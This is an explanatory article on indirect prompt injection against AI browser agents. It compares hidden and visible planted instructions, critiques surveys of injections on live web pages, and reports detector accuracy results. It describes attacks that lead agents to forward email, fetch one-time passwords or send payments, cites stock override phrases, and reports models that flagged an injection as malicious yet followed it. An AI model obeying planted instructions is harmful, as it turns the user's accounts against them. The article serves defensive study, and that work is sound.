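# Visible but unnoticed prompt injections, and what removing hidden text can and cannot prevent

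## How agents read pages, and why defenders began with hidden text

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a file. An AI system that reads the material while doing a task for its user may follow those instructions as if the user had given them. The attack is most serious against agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user, such as clicking, sending messages or running commands. If an agent follows the planted instructions, the attacker can use whatever accounts and tools the user has given the agent.

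Suppose a user asks a browser's built-in agent to summarise a hotel's web page. Among the guest reviews, somebody has posted a line asking AI systems to open the user's mailbox and forward the latest message to an outside address. A human visitor would take the line for vandalism and move on. The agent receives it in the same stream of text as the user's request, and may comply. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes a similar case, a test in which the security team at Brave, a browser company, planted instructions on a page and then asked Comet, Perplexity's AI browser, to summarise it. Comet went to other sites where the user had logged in and, among other things, fetched one-time passwords from the user's email.

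### Data and instructions in one stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short pieces of text, and predicts each next token from all the tokens so far. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the web page reach it as one sequence. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a form field meant for a name or a date. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending their own command and the user's input to the database separately, so that the database never treats the input as a command. David C argues that this fix can't work for a language model, because the model has no inner distinction between data and instructions, and that the problem may never go away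 entirely.

Developers do try to mark the difference by wrapping each stretch of a model's input in role tags, which label it as coming from the developer, the user or a tool. A web page is supposed to arrive under the tool label and count as information only. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) examines why injections keep working despite the tags, and distinguishes two ways a model might resist one. It might perceive the role, recognising that the text comes from a web page and is therefore data, or it might have memorised what attacks tend to look like. Role perception carries over to new kinds of attack, while memorisation is brittle. Some of the evidence cited in the paper points to memorisation. One group of researchers found that models detect injections by shallow cues such as word matching, and others found that moving instructions from one role to another often left the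 output unchanged.

If that is right, it matters for visible text, because a model that recognises attacks by stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" has no such phrase to detect in a plain-prose injection, a planted instruction worded like the ordinary content around it. David C advises developers against filters that block known bad phrases on similar grounds, because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. Training and clear marking of outside content lower the rate at which models comply with injections, but not to zero, and Vardanyan argues that even a 1% failure rate is too high for an agent with access to a user's bank, email and employer's systems.

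The idea and its name come from Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Their main real-world target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the user's open page if they switched on a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser. The researchers put instructions in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source code that browsers don't display, and the chatbot followed them. In one test, it used a chat about tomorrow's weather to try to get the user's real name. In another, it promised a gift card and urged the user to follow a link. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed certain requests, but not when the same requests came from a page.

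### The four page views

A person sees a page as the browser draws it, while an agent gets a converted version, called its page view. The conversion determines which planted text reaches the model. Page views have four common forms.

The HTML source keeps everything, including comments, elements that the page's styling hides, and labels meant for other software. But the raw source is impractical for large pages because it is so long. Vardanyan found that a single form field for a weight in kilograms could take more than 100 lines of HTML.

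Extracted text is what remains after a program strips out a page's markup, and it is often in a lightweight format called Markdown. Comments and scripts are usually removed. Some programs also remove text that the page's styling hides, but a simple converter that never applies the styling will keep it. Colour, size and position are always lost. A sentence in tiny grey type at the foot of the page comes out in the same plain characters as the headline, so the model cannot tell that a person would probably have missed it.

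Browsers also build an accessibility tree, a structured outline of the page's headings, buttons, fields and labels for assistive tools such as screen readers. The weight field takes up only a few lines in this tree, and Microsoft's Playwright tool for connecting agents to browsers relies on it. The tree normally omits elements that the page's styling sets not to display, but it keeps white text on a white background, text positioned outside the visible area, and labels written only for people who cannot see the screen. Vardanyan adds that the tree may not show which of several overlapping elements is on top.

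A screenshot holds only pixels, so it leaves out HTML comments, as well as text outside the captured area until the agent scrolls there. Text that differs very slightly in colour from its background still changes the pixel values, so a model might in principle read what a person cannot.

Mudryi, Chaklosh and Wójcik (2025) found in *The Hidden Dangers of Browsing AI Agents* that the agents they reviewed most commonly read a page by parsing its code, with visual analysis of the rendered page as the alternative. Many agents combine the two. WebVoyager, a research agent, uses screenshots along with information from the page's code, and Vardanyan recommends accessibility trees supplemented by occasional screenshots, because each captures things the other misses. Combining them also helps an attacker, whose text needs to reach the agent through only one of the views.

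### A scale of visibility

Planted text varies in how likely a person is to see it, and that likelihood corresponds only loosely to which views of the page include the text.

| Visibility to a person | Example | Page views that carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Not rendered at all | An instruction in an HTML comment, or in an element that the styling switches off | HTML source; extracted text with some converters; rarely the accessibility tree; never a screenshot |
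| Rendered but imperceptible | White text on a white background, or type one pixel high | HTML source, extracted text and accessibility tree; a screenshot only if the colours differ slightly |
| Inconspicuous | Pale grey fine print in a footer, or a line deep in a long document | All four, though a screenshot only if the agent scrolls that far |
| Plainly visible but unread | A comment in normal type under a public bug report that the user never opens | All four, with the same limit on screenshots |
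| Plainly visible but worded as ordinary content | An email in which the planted request resembles routine office business | All four |

Hidden text is text that software can extract but a person cannot see in the rendered page, either because it is not rendered or because it is imperceptible. It includes certain invisible Unicode characters, which take up no space on the screen, sit inside an otherwise normal sentence, and can be carried with it into any text-based view. Inconspicuous text is text that a person could see but rarely notices. An email worded as ordinary business poses a different problem from all of these, because its recipient may read every word and still not recognise it as an attack.

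The founding paper already included a visible injection. Besides Bing Chat, Greshake and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, and placed their instructions in a comment inside a software package. Anybody who opened the file could have read it. They pointed out that automated testing would miss such a comment and that only a person reviewing the code by hand could catch it. The attack worked without concealment, though it was much less effective inside larger applications.

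### Why defenders began with hidden text

Most of the well-known demonstrations, however, relied on concealment. Greshake and colleagues used HTML comments against Bing Chat, and Brave's team used comments and white-on-white text against Comet. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to approve the candidate.

OWASP, a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists of security risks many companies use as a baseline, has put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications in every edition. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* states that injections "do not need to be human-visible/readable" as long as the model parses the content. In its example of an attack through a web page, a user asks for a summary of a page that contains hidden instructions. In another scenario, an attacker alters a document that an AI system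 later retrieves, with no mention of hiding anything.

OWASP (2026) replaced that edition in August 2026 but kept the same position on visibility. According to the summary of the current entry in HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), the input need not come from a user, be human-readable or be visible in the rendered page. Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for agents, gives a matching summary. Neither the entry nor its ranking shows how often attackers hide their text, or whether people notice text that is in plain view. OWASP based a quarter of the ranking on recorded incidents and the rest on a vote among practitioners. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), prompt injection would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because organisations work hard to block it,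 so few clean cases reach the public databases.

A defender who follows the OWASP wording will naturally start with text that people cannot see. The security company Trend Micro advises checking whether the model responds to invisible text and, if it does, keeping that text out of the input. This approach is attractive because a program can measure whether text is visible without judging what it means, so rewording the text does not help the attacker. A page that shows people one thing and gives software another is also suspicious in itself.

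### How a hidden-text filter works

A hidden-text filter removes or flags content that a person could not see before the model reads the page. It first renders the page in a real browser engine, because styling and scripts determine what appears and this is hard to tell from the source code alone. It then checks the final style and position of each element that contains text, and drops those that are switched off, fully transparent, set in type too small to read, outside the area a visitor can scroll to, or behind an image. Finally, it strips invisible characters from the remaining text. HackerDNA lists the usual ones as zero-width characters, variation selectors and the Unicode "tag" block.

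A filter that removes text hidden by its colour needs a threshold, and no threshold removes the text people overlook while sparing text that is merely hard to read. The usual measure is the contrast ratio, (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ and L₂ are the luminances of the lighter and darker colours, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Identical colours give 1, and black on white gives 21. A common pale grey on white gives about 1.6, which most people can make out if they look for it. The web's accessibility guidelines recommend at least 4.5 for ordinary body text, but a filter that deleted everything below 4.5 would delete a good deal of legitimate text, since many working sites, as Vardanyan notes, do not fully comply with those guidelines. A filter that deleted only text with a ratio close to 1 would leave the pale grey in place.

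Legitimate pages also hide useful content, such as collapsed menus and labels for screen readers. Vardanyan describes sites that place tooltips and help text at the end of the page's code, away from the fields they explain, and an agent filling in a form may need that text. Filters can also miss malicious text. Words drawn inside an image have no font size or colour for a filter to inspect, and cleaning the extracted text achieves little if the agent can also fetch the raw source through another tool. Much hidden text doesn't appear in screenshots, so an agent that works only from them needs less filtering.

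### Three assumptions

Anyone who relies mainly on such a filter assumes that most attacks are hidden, that attackers need to hide them, and that a person who could see the text would notice it and act. Surveys of live web pages, experiments with human readers and several real incidents test these assumptions.

Counting can show whether most attacks are hidden. The hidden share is the most that a filter for hidden text can remove, as long as attackers keep using their current methods.

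Attackers' habit of hiding text doesn't show that they need to hide it, because habits can change. An attacker who controls a whole website can style text however they like, and may hide it because that is easy and keeps other visitors from complaining. Someone who can only post a review or a comment usually cannot choose colours or font sizes, and is left with visible words or invisible characters. An attacker who runs into a filter can also move the same instruction into fine print and try again. Security researchers call this an adaptive attack, meaning one that the attacker revises in response to the target's behaviour. HackerDNA notes that input filters become less effective against attackers who adapt.

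The assumption about people is the most demanding. The user has to open the page, reach the passage, understand that somebody wrote it for the agent, and step in before the agent acts. But a user who asks for a summary has generally decided not to read the page. Those who do read it use what Vardanyan calls selective attention to get through a web full of footers, notices and legal text. Even someone who carefully reads every word of a plain-prose injection may find nothing to object to.

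## Two surveys of injected instructions on the public web

Two surveys published in the spring of 2026 counted injected instructions on live web pages. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) classed about 87% of the instructions they found as invisible to human visitors. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) that visible plain text was the most common delivery method, at 37.8%. Much of the difference comes from where each team looked and what each meant by "visible".

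### How the larger survey found its cases

Khodayari and colleagues worked mainly from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed about half of its October 2025 edition, or 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running an AI classifier on all that text would have cost too much, so they searched for 3,963 phrases like "ignore previous instructions". They built the list by collecting wording from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, then swapping in alternative verbs and nouns. They ran similar searches on Censys and Shodan, two services that scan the internet for connected servers and record the replies.

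The searches produced 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The researchers accepted every match in an HTTP header, a short labelled field that a server sends with a page and that browsers do not display, because ordinary web software has no reason to put such a phrase there. They grouped the other matches by wording and position, inspected a sample of 1,000 groups to learn what the harmless ones looked like, and then checked representative pages in a browser. They read the remaining undecided matches one at a time. They counted a passage only if it worked as an instruction to an AI system, rather than quoting or explaining one. This left 15,387 confirmed instances on 11,722 pages. Common Crawl supplied 9,676 of those pages, or about eight for every million URLs searched.

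Many of the instances are copies of one another. One host accounted for 2,180 of them. The researchers sorted all the wordings into 363 templates, and 54 of these covered 95% of the instances. The most common template, an instruction for the model to return random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. A few site owners can therefore shift the totals considerably by choosing where to put their text.

### Who planted the instructions, and why

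Website operators planted 78.4% of the instances on their own sites. Another 20.1% were in material that platforms host for others, such as job advertisements, and only 1.4% were in users' comments or forum posts.

The largest group, 8,894 instances, tried to disrupt whatever AI system read the page, nearly always by asking for junk output. In 4,093 cases the author wanted to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted work. Another 3,096 were meant to expose bots, typically by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. One of these, in a job advertisement, asked human readers to disregard it, so its author evidently expected people to see it. Some 1,521 instances sought better reviews, citations or rankings, 48 of them for a job candidate. Only 13 tried to steal data. (An instance could have more than one purpose, and 2,632 had none that the researchers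 could identify.)

Most of the people who wrote these instructions, then, were site owners trying to block scrapers, the programs that copy pages in bulk. Their habits are weak evidence of what an attacker would do to get into a user's mailbox, particularly an attacker who can only post a review or a comment. Attackers limited to reviews and comments belong to the 1.4%, and Common Crawl under-represents the places where they mostly write, because it leaves out pages behind logins and most social media.

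### Where the text sat

| Location | Instances | Share of all | Would an agent receive it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP headers | 7,887 | 51% | Only if it reads the raw server response |
| Structured data, mostly written for search engines | 1,996 | 13% | Rarely, unless it reads the HTML source |
| Comments in the code | 675 | 4% | Only if it reads the HTML source |
| Page metadata | 221 | 1% | Rarely, unless it reads the HTML source |
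| Page elements, concealed | 2,703 | 18% | Often, in text-based page views |
| Page elements, visible | 236 | 2% | Yes |
| Page elements, gone when the researchers checked | 1,583 | 10% | Unknown |
| Page elements on pages that would not load | 86 | 1% | Unknown |

Browsers never render headers, structured data, comments or metadata, which together hold 10,779 instances, or 70% of the total. Adding the 2,703 concealed page elements gives the 87%. Censys and Shodan probably raised the share of headers, since they record server replies, but most instances from Common Crawl were also in unrendered places. Even if all 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan were in such places, at least 62% of the Common Crawl instances were too.

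The 87% is a poor guide to what a hidden-text filter would remove, however. Headers appear in none of the four common page views, so about half of the instances would never reach an ordinary browser agent, with or without a filter. An agent that works from extracted text would usually miss the comments and structured data as well. For such an agent the instructions that matter are the ones in page elements, and there the researchers could still check 2,939. They classed 236 of these as visible, which is 8%. (Their own figure of 5.1% also counts the elements that had disappeared or would not load.)

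The visible share is higher when counted by website. The visible cases came from 34 hosts and the concealed ones from 139, so if no host had both kinds, about one site in five showed its instruction openly. The researchers checked visibility in January 2026, three months after the archive's snapshot. By then about a third of the page-element instructions had gone, some because a job listing had closed or a form had changed. Including these missing cases could raise or lower the visible share. Visible text may have been more common among them than among the remaining cases, because instructions meant to catch bots in application forms are sometimes addressed partly to people.

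### What the visibility test counts as hidden

To test a page element, the researchers loaded the page in Chrome without a visible window, waited 30 seconds for scripts to finish, found the matched text and checked it against ten conditions. Several conditions clearly show that a person could not see the text, such as styling that switched the element off altogether (281 elements) or type no more than one pixel high (1,358). But the three conditions that caught the most cases would also catch text that a person could read.

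The most common technique was low contrast, with 2,397 cases, or 89% of everything classed as concealed. The researchers describe it as matching the colour of the text to its background, but they flagged any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5, the accessibility threshold for body text. Text just below that ratio is still clearly visible. The ratio depends on the luminance of each colour. W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)*, the official guide to the rule, defines luminance as a weighted sum of the colour's red, green and blue light, each measured from 0 to 1. The weights are 0.2126 for red, 0.7152 for green and 0.0722 for blue. Colour codes don't give the amounts of light directly. For all but the darkest shades, a stored value c (also from 0 to 1) converts to ((c + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4.

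The survey's rule counts an instruction written in the grey #777777 on a white page as concealed, although most people can read it without difficulty. Each of the grey's three channels is 119 out of 255, or 0.467, which converts to about 0.1845. The channels are equal and their weights add up to 1, so the grey's luminance is also about 0.1845. White has a luminance of 1. The contrast formula adds 0.05 to each luminance, so the ratio is 1.05 / 0.2345, or about 4.48, just under the threshold. WebAIM's *Contrast and Color Accessibility*, a guide from a web accessibility organisation, calls #777777 a "commonly-used shade of gray".

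W3C set the threshold at 4.5 for readers with reduced eyesight, not to mark the limit of what people can see. It starts from 3, an older standard's minimum for readers with normal vision, and multiplies by 1.5 to allow for the lost contrast sensitivity that goes with 20/40 eyesight, which is typical at about age 80. By the older standard, most readers can therefore read text with a contrast ratio between 3 and 4.5. W3C also accepts 3 for large type, but the survey's published criterion does not include that exception.

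The researchers also counted 1,802 elements as hidden because they lay outside the viewport, the part of a page that fits in the browser window. Their description of the test mentions no scrolling, and they separately counted text pushed to positions that no visitor can reach, finding only 20 cases. Presumably, then, many of the 1,802 were ordinary text further down the page. Elements outside the viewport appeared on 131 of the 139 hosts with concealed text, as one would expect if the test picked up anything below the first screenful.

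Occlusion, meaning that another element covers the text, accounted for 1,860 cases. The test would detect text that was covered deliberately, but it might also detect text behind a cookie notice. The researchers used a browser function that returns nothing for points outside the window, so text lower on the page could also be counted as covered unless they scrolled to each element.

This also casts doubt on Khodayari and colleagues' conclusion that visible instructions are concentrated in the parts of a page that load first. Of the 236 visible instructions, 69% were at the top left of the page, and no more than 1.3% were in sidebars or footers. But a test that treats everything below the first screen as hidden would produce the same pattern wherever people put visible instructions. Nearly all fine print at the foot of long pages, a typical kind of inconspicuous text, would count as concealed.

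The published counts allow a rough correction. At least 1,358 of the 2,703 concealed elements were invisible by any standard, because their type was a pixel high or less. If all the others had been legible, the visible share of the checkable elements would be 54% instead of 8%. That assumption is extreme, since some of the others were certainly switched off or shrunk to nothing. The totals for each condition do not narrow the range much, because a typical element met about three conditions. Even at 54%, the visible text would be only about a tenth of all 15,387 instances, not counting any among the instances nobody could check.

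### What a phrase search misses

The search method probably matters more than the visibility test. Khodayari and colleagues state that their list may miss implicit, disguised and non-English instructions and cannot find text inside images, so they call their total a lower bound. A plain-prose injection would contain none of the 3,963 phrases and would not appear in the data.

The survey probably understates the share of injections that are visible, because its search phrases favor the kind that authors are most likely to hide. A line ordering AI systems to ignore their instructions looks bizarre on a business's home page, so its author has a motive to hide it. An author who words the request as a notice or a recommendation has much less need to. The choice of phrases also biases the survey's finding that 99% of injections try to override the model's task directly, since most of the phrases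 on the list do that.

Two smaller biases are harder to assess. A site can recognise an AI agent and send it a different page from the one it sends an archive's crawler, in which case Common Crawl would hold only the clean version. The reviewers also gave priority to candidates with signs of concealment. They then examined the remaining matches, but concealment may have led them to confirm some doubtful cases.

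### Whether models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the instructions they collected work. They picked 100 distinct prompts at random, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the page. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs, and the researchers inspected every answer by hand.

| Format given to the model | Runs in which it obeyed the planted text | Runs that ended in an error |
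|---|---|---|
| Plain text, with the markup stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Snapshot, a structured outline of the rendered page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML source | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Raw server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The highest rate of obeying injected instructions, 8.0%, came from the three smallest models reading plain text. The other groups obeyed in 2.4% to 3.4% of plain-text runs. Across all formats, the two closed-source models, GPT-5.4 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 mini, obeyed in only 5 of their 800 runs and pointed out the injection in about a quarter of the 800. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction as malicious but still followed it.

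The researchers' explanation is that HTML and snapshots preserve signs that the text was hidden, such as the styling used to hide it, while plain text presents it as one more sentence of the article. That is plausible, but part of the low compliance on HTML and raw responses comes from models that ran out of room before producing an answer, because those formats are long.

The plain-text rate may be too low. Stripping the markup from a page removes its comments, and the headers never enter the text. If the sample included prompts from comments or headers, some models were summarising pages that did not contain the instruction, and the rate among pages where it survived would be higher than 3.9%.

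If models resist hidden instructions because the markup shows that the text is hidden, then an agent that reads HTML may be no better protected against a visible instruction, such as one in an ordinary footer, than an agent that reads plain text. The trials did not compare hidden prompts with visible ones, so this remains a guess. They also covered only one-off summaries, where obeying a planted instruction produces a bad summary. The researchers did not test whether an agent would go on to send an email or make a payment.

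### Unit 42's count of visible text

Unit 42 used its own telemetry, the data that a security company gathers from its products and scanners, and sorted the instructions it detected by delivery method. The largest category, at 37.8%, was visible plaintext, which it defined as a prompt placed in a page's content as plain text, with no concealment. Text in the attributes of HTML tags, which browsers do not show as part of the page, made up 19.8%, and text that the page's styling stops browsers from displaying made up 16.9%. Zero-sized text made up 6.5%, text in the same colour as its background 4.9%, and text positioned off the screen 3.5%.

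The five concealment methods add up to 51.6%, so hidden text was the majority in Unit 42's data, but a much smaller majority than in the other survey. Another 10.6% falls under "others", which may include both hidden and visible text.

Two of the report's examples of visible text were in page footers, which Unit 42 notes are "typically overlooked by viewers". One footer, on a site impersonating an online betting brand, presented the site as the brand's official Indian home and the only source to trust, in the hope that an AI system would recommend it to people looking for somewhere to bet. A visitor who did read it could easily take it for marketing copy, and a search for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" might well miss it.

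The other was at the end of a page on a personal website. It began as a copyright notice, with the usual limits on reproduction, then gave instructions for readers who work at a company. Unit 42 classed it as an attempt to extract sensitive information, such as a company's contact data, and gave it the highest severity rating. The ratings reflect the author's intent, however, and Unit 42 does not report that any agent obeyed either footer. If the pages were longer than one screen, Khodayari and colleagues' test would probably have counted both texts as hidden.

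Unit 42 gives no sample size and does not explain how it selected pages. Its telemetry is not a random sample of the web, because a security company's products cover the sites its customers visit and those it has reason to inspect. It is also unclear whether the percentages count prompts or pages, which matters because about a quarter of the affected pages held more than one prompt, and a single scam advertisement contained 24 attempts. The 37.8% figure shows that visible injections are common among the injections one large security company detects, but it cannot support a precise estimate beyond that.

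The twelve numbered cases in the report also give a different impression from the percentages. Only the two footers used visible text. All four attempts to make an agent spend money, including one to send $5,000 through PayPal, used concealment. Unit 42 presumably picked the cases for their interest, so they can't be used to estimate frequency, but they are consistent with the idea that people with more to gain have so far tended to hide their instructions.

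Google described a third survey in *AI threats in the wild* (April 2026). Its researchers searched several editions of Common Crawl for well-known injection phrases, then discarded false matches using Gemini, followed by human reviewers. They found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to deter AI agents. The malicious category grew 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The researchers did not break the results down by visibility. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, a news report on this scan and a similar one by the security company Forcepoint, lists the most common tricks as shrinking text, making it nearly transparent and tagging it as hidden, but gives no counts.

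Neither survey weights pages by how often agents open them, so an instruction on an abandoned hobby site counts as much as one on a busy shopping page. Khodayari and colleagues found that injections were less common among the 10,000 most popular domains and much more common beyond the top 100,000. Job listings and shopping were among the exceptions, with higher rates even on some of the more popular sites. An agent that applies for jobs or compares prices for its user will therefore probably find planted instructions on more than eight of every million pages it opens.

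## What a deployed browser agent met on the pages it read

A company that runs a browser agent can count injections on the pages its users' agents open, including login-protected pages that no archive holds. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *BrowseSafe++*, using pages that a deployed agent read over about a year. The team works at Perplexity, so the agent is presumably Comet. In their collection, about nine in ten injections are in text that a visitor could read, such as paragraphs, comments, shared documents and emails. Only about 8% are in places that browsers do not display. These shares are distorted because the team was building a benchmark, a fixed set of test cases for detectors and agents, and their rules favoured visible text.

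### From a million suspicious pages to 38,675 pairs

The agent screens pages with a language-model classifier. Chen and colleagues collected every page that this classifier flagged between 1 September 2025 and 21 September 2026, about 603,000, and up to 3,000 more a day that matched one of 25 text patterns. Removing duplicates left about 1,093,000 pages. They asked three other models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, whether each page contained an instruction meant to draw an agent away from its task. Each model answered twice, and the researchers kept the 58,036 pages (5.3%) that got at least four yes answers out of six.

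By that standard, most of the classifier's alarms were false. Even if every surviving page had come from the 603,000, only about one alarm in ten would have been correct. The vote also makes mistakes, and an injection worded well enough to make the three models disagree would be left out of the collection.

The pages a user's agent reads may contain private information, so Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote the text around each injection with invented names and facts, leaving the injection unchanged. Claude Sonnet 5 checked the rewritten pages, and human reviewers looked at about a tenth of them. The team made two versions of each page, an attacked one with the injection and a control without it, and converted both into HTML, Markdown, an accessibility tree and a screenshot. After further checks, 32,187 pairs from live pages remained. Another 6,488 came from Perplexity's earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe,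 whose injections are synthetic.

### Where the injections were

| Group | Placements and number of attacked pages | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places where users usually write | Comments and other user-generated blocks 9,960; shared documents 8,432; emails and messages 3,654; material on code-hosting sites 1,650 | 23,696 | 61.3% |
| Ordinary paragraphs | Inline paragraphs 11,105 | 11,105 | 28.7% |
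| Hidden carriers | Data attributes 712; structured data 700; hidden text 586; hidden form fields 486; descriptive attributes 388; HTML comments 246; image descriptions and screen-reader labels 136 | 3,254 | 8.4% |
| Visible but easily skipped | Footers 211; table cells 100; list items 92; the end of long documents 41 | 444 | 1.1% |
| Other | Links whose text and destination differ 104; injections that involve more than one page 72 | 176 | 0.5% |

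Footers and the ends of long documents, the classic hiding places for visible text, are almost absent. The labels record only position, not size or colour, so some of the 11,105 paragraphs could be fine print or faint text.

Most of the injections are also openly worded. Chen and colleagues classed 37,095 of them, or 96%, as explicit commands, 1,182 as indirect and 398 as "stealth", their term for language that blends in with the page. A person who read one of the explicit commands would probably find it strange. In about a quarter of the pairs, the injection is in a different language from the page, most often an English instruction on a non-English page. If such text goes unnoticed, it is mainly because nobody reads that part of the page. But the collection is weak evidence of how common plain-prose injections are, because the classifier, the text patterns and the vote all find explicit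 commands more easily.

Some of the people who wrote these passages may not have meant to attack an agent. The largest category, with 9,672 pages, is role manipulation, which means trying to give the agent a new role. People also write such prompts for their own AI tools and keep them in shared documents or post them on forums. The three-model vote should have removed those, but a model that sees only the page can't always tell what the author intended.

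### What the screenshot rule did to the count

Chen and colleagues wanted to compare detectors across page views, so they required every injection to appear in all four, including the screenshot, which shows only what the browser draws. When an injection was missing from a view, they moved it to another place on the page and checked again, and after three failed attempts they dropped the pair. An instruction that came from an HTML comment could therefore end up in a paragraph or be dropped from the collection, and both outcomes raise the visible share. As a result, the 8% does not measure how often attackers hide text on the web, or even how often they hid it on the pages this agent read.

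The published numbers allow only a rough correction. This step removed 14,882 pairs, some of them because the control page looked suspicious. If the placement labels record where each injection originally was, and all the removed pairs were hidden ones, hidden carriers would make up about 34% of the pairs that reached this step. If the labels record positions after a move, the hidden share could be even higher, because Chen and colleagues do not report how many injections they moved. The labels mark 246 pairs as HTML comments, which no screenshot can show, so apparently either some labels record the original position or the check let some cases through.

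The synthetic pages probably supply much of the remaining hidden text. The earlier benchmark's test set had 781 of its 1,835 attacks (43%) in hidden carriers. At that rate, the 6,488 synthetic pairs would account for most of the 3,254 hidden cases, and the live pages for very few. Authors on the live web surely hide text more often than that, since Khodayari and colleagues found that most injections on public pages were invisible to visitors. The screenshot rule presumably moved or removed most of the hidden text that the agent's classifier had flagged.

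### Why the count differs from the surveys of the public web

Even without the screenshot rule, this collection would probably contain more visible text than the two surveys found. Much of the difference comes from which pages each one covered. Khodayari and colleagues found about half of their instances in HTTP headers, which ordinary browser agents don't read. According to Help Net Security, Google's scan drew on a repository of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages a month and concentrated on static sites such as blogs and forums, leaving out social media. Perplexity's agent opens whatever its user needs. News sites and blogs are the largest group in the benchmark, with 12,025 pairs, but shared documents supply 6,612, social profiles and feeds 2,629, email 1,355, and checkout pages 183.

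Site operators wrote about four-fifths of the injections in the survey by Khodayari and colleagues, whereas 61% of those in the benchmark are in places where users usually write. Comments are normally visible because their authors rarely control the styling. People who write shared documents or emails can hide text more easily, since both formats allow white or tiny type.

The aims of the live and synthetic injections differ too. Chen and colleagues labelled 16,707 injections as attempts to make the agent take an unauthorised action. The synthetic pages could account for at most 6,488 of these, so more than 10,000 came from live pages. Chen and colleagues also labelled 6,887 cases as data theft, but most of these could be synthetic, because Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) write in *BrowseSafe* that nearly all of their synthetic attacks come down to data theft or something like it.

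The search method matters as well. Khodayari and colleagues, and the company Forcepoint in the other scan that Help Net Security describes, searched for stock phrases, whereas a classifier can flag an injection that contains none. This may be one reason the live injections in the benchmark are so varied. It includes at least 30,552 distinct texts in 32,187 pairs, whereas 54 templates covered 95% of the instances in the survey. (The two measures are not equivalent, since the survey grouped similar wordings together and the benchmark merged only texts that matched after normalisation.)

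Chen and colleagues also do not report how many pages the agent read in total, so nobody can calculate from their benchmark how often an agent meets an injection. The benchmark does show what kinds of injection an agent meets when it works in people's accounts, which the crawls could not show.

### Hidden and visible injections as targets for a detector

Some defenders use a detector, a model that reads the page and decides whether it contains an injection, alongside a hidden-text filter or instead of one. The limits of the filter would matter less if detectors caught visible injections as reliably as hidden ones. Zhang and colleagues tested whether they do, using text from real websites wrapped in generated HTML. They inserted some injections into hidden parts of the page and had a language model work others into visible paragraphs, lists, tables and footers so that they fitted the surrounding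 text.

They then averaged the balanced accuracy of more than 20 detectors. Balanced accuracy is the mean of two rates, the share of attacks a detector catches and the share of harmless pages it lets through, so guessing would score 50%. The average was 91.6% for injections in hidden form fields and data attributes, 90.9% for HTML comments, 87.4% for hidden text and 86.8% for descriptive attributes. For injections rewritten into paragraphs, it was 74.0% in one group and 75.4% in another, and the two groups together contained 1,028 attacks. The average was lowest for injections in footers, at 69.1%, but there were only 15 of these. Only two attacks were in table cells and nine in list items, too few to support a conclusion.

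The detectors' balanced accuracy was 11 to 18 points lower for attacks in visible paragraphs than for attacks in hidden carriers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of attacks caught and the share of harmless pages correctly identified as harmless. If the detectors faced the same harmless pages throughout, the share of attacks they caught was about 23 to 35 points lower in visible paragraphs.

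However, wording rather than visibility may have made these attacks harder to detect. The hidden injections were fixed texts, while the visible ones were rewritten to suit the page, so placement and wording changed together. Wording certainly had its own effect, as average balanced accuracy was 84.6% for explicit commands, 78.1% for indirect ones and 75.3% for the stealth style. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a separate comparison of detectors for web agents, also found that they largely fail when an attack contains no explicit instruction. An openly worded command might therefore be about as easy to detect in a visible paragraph as in a comment.

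Zhang and colleagues also trained a detector, which caught 84.1% of attacks according to the paper. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* gave its detection rate as 91%, but 91.2% is its balanced accuracy. When they left some placements out of the training data and tested on those, its F1 score fell from 0.905 to 0.788. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. New types of attack caused a smaller drop, and new websites caused no such drop. A detector that has learned where injections usually appear may do badly when an attacker puts one somewhere else.

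### False alarms and missed attacks

For the newer benchmark, Chen and colleagues tested 16 models as detectors on 18,350 pages, half of which contained an attack. The table gives scores for five of the strongest models and for BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector the team trained on the benchmark's training pairs. F1 is out of 100.

| Detector | F1, HTML | Harmless pages flagged, HTML | F1, Markdown | Harmless pages flagged, Markdown |
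|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 | 14.32% | 91.30 | 15.10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 | 20.99% | 88.96 | 21.21% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.85 | 22.71% | 90.07 | 19.18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 | 25.32% | 89.54 | 20.98% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 | 4.03% | 84.89 | 3.77% |
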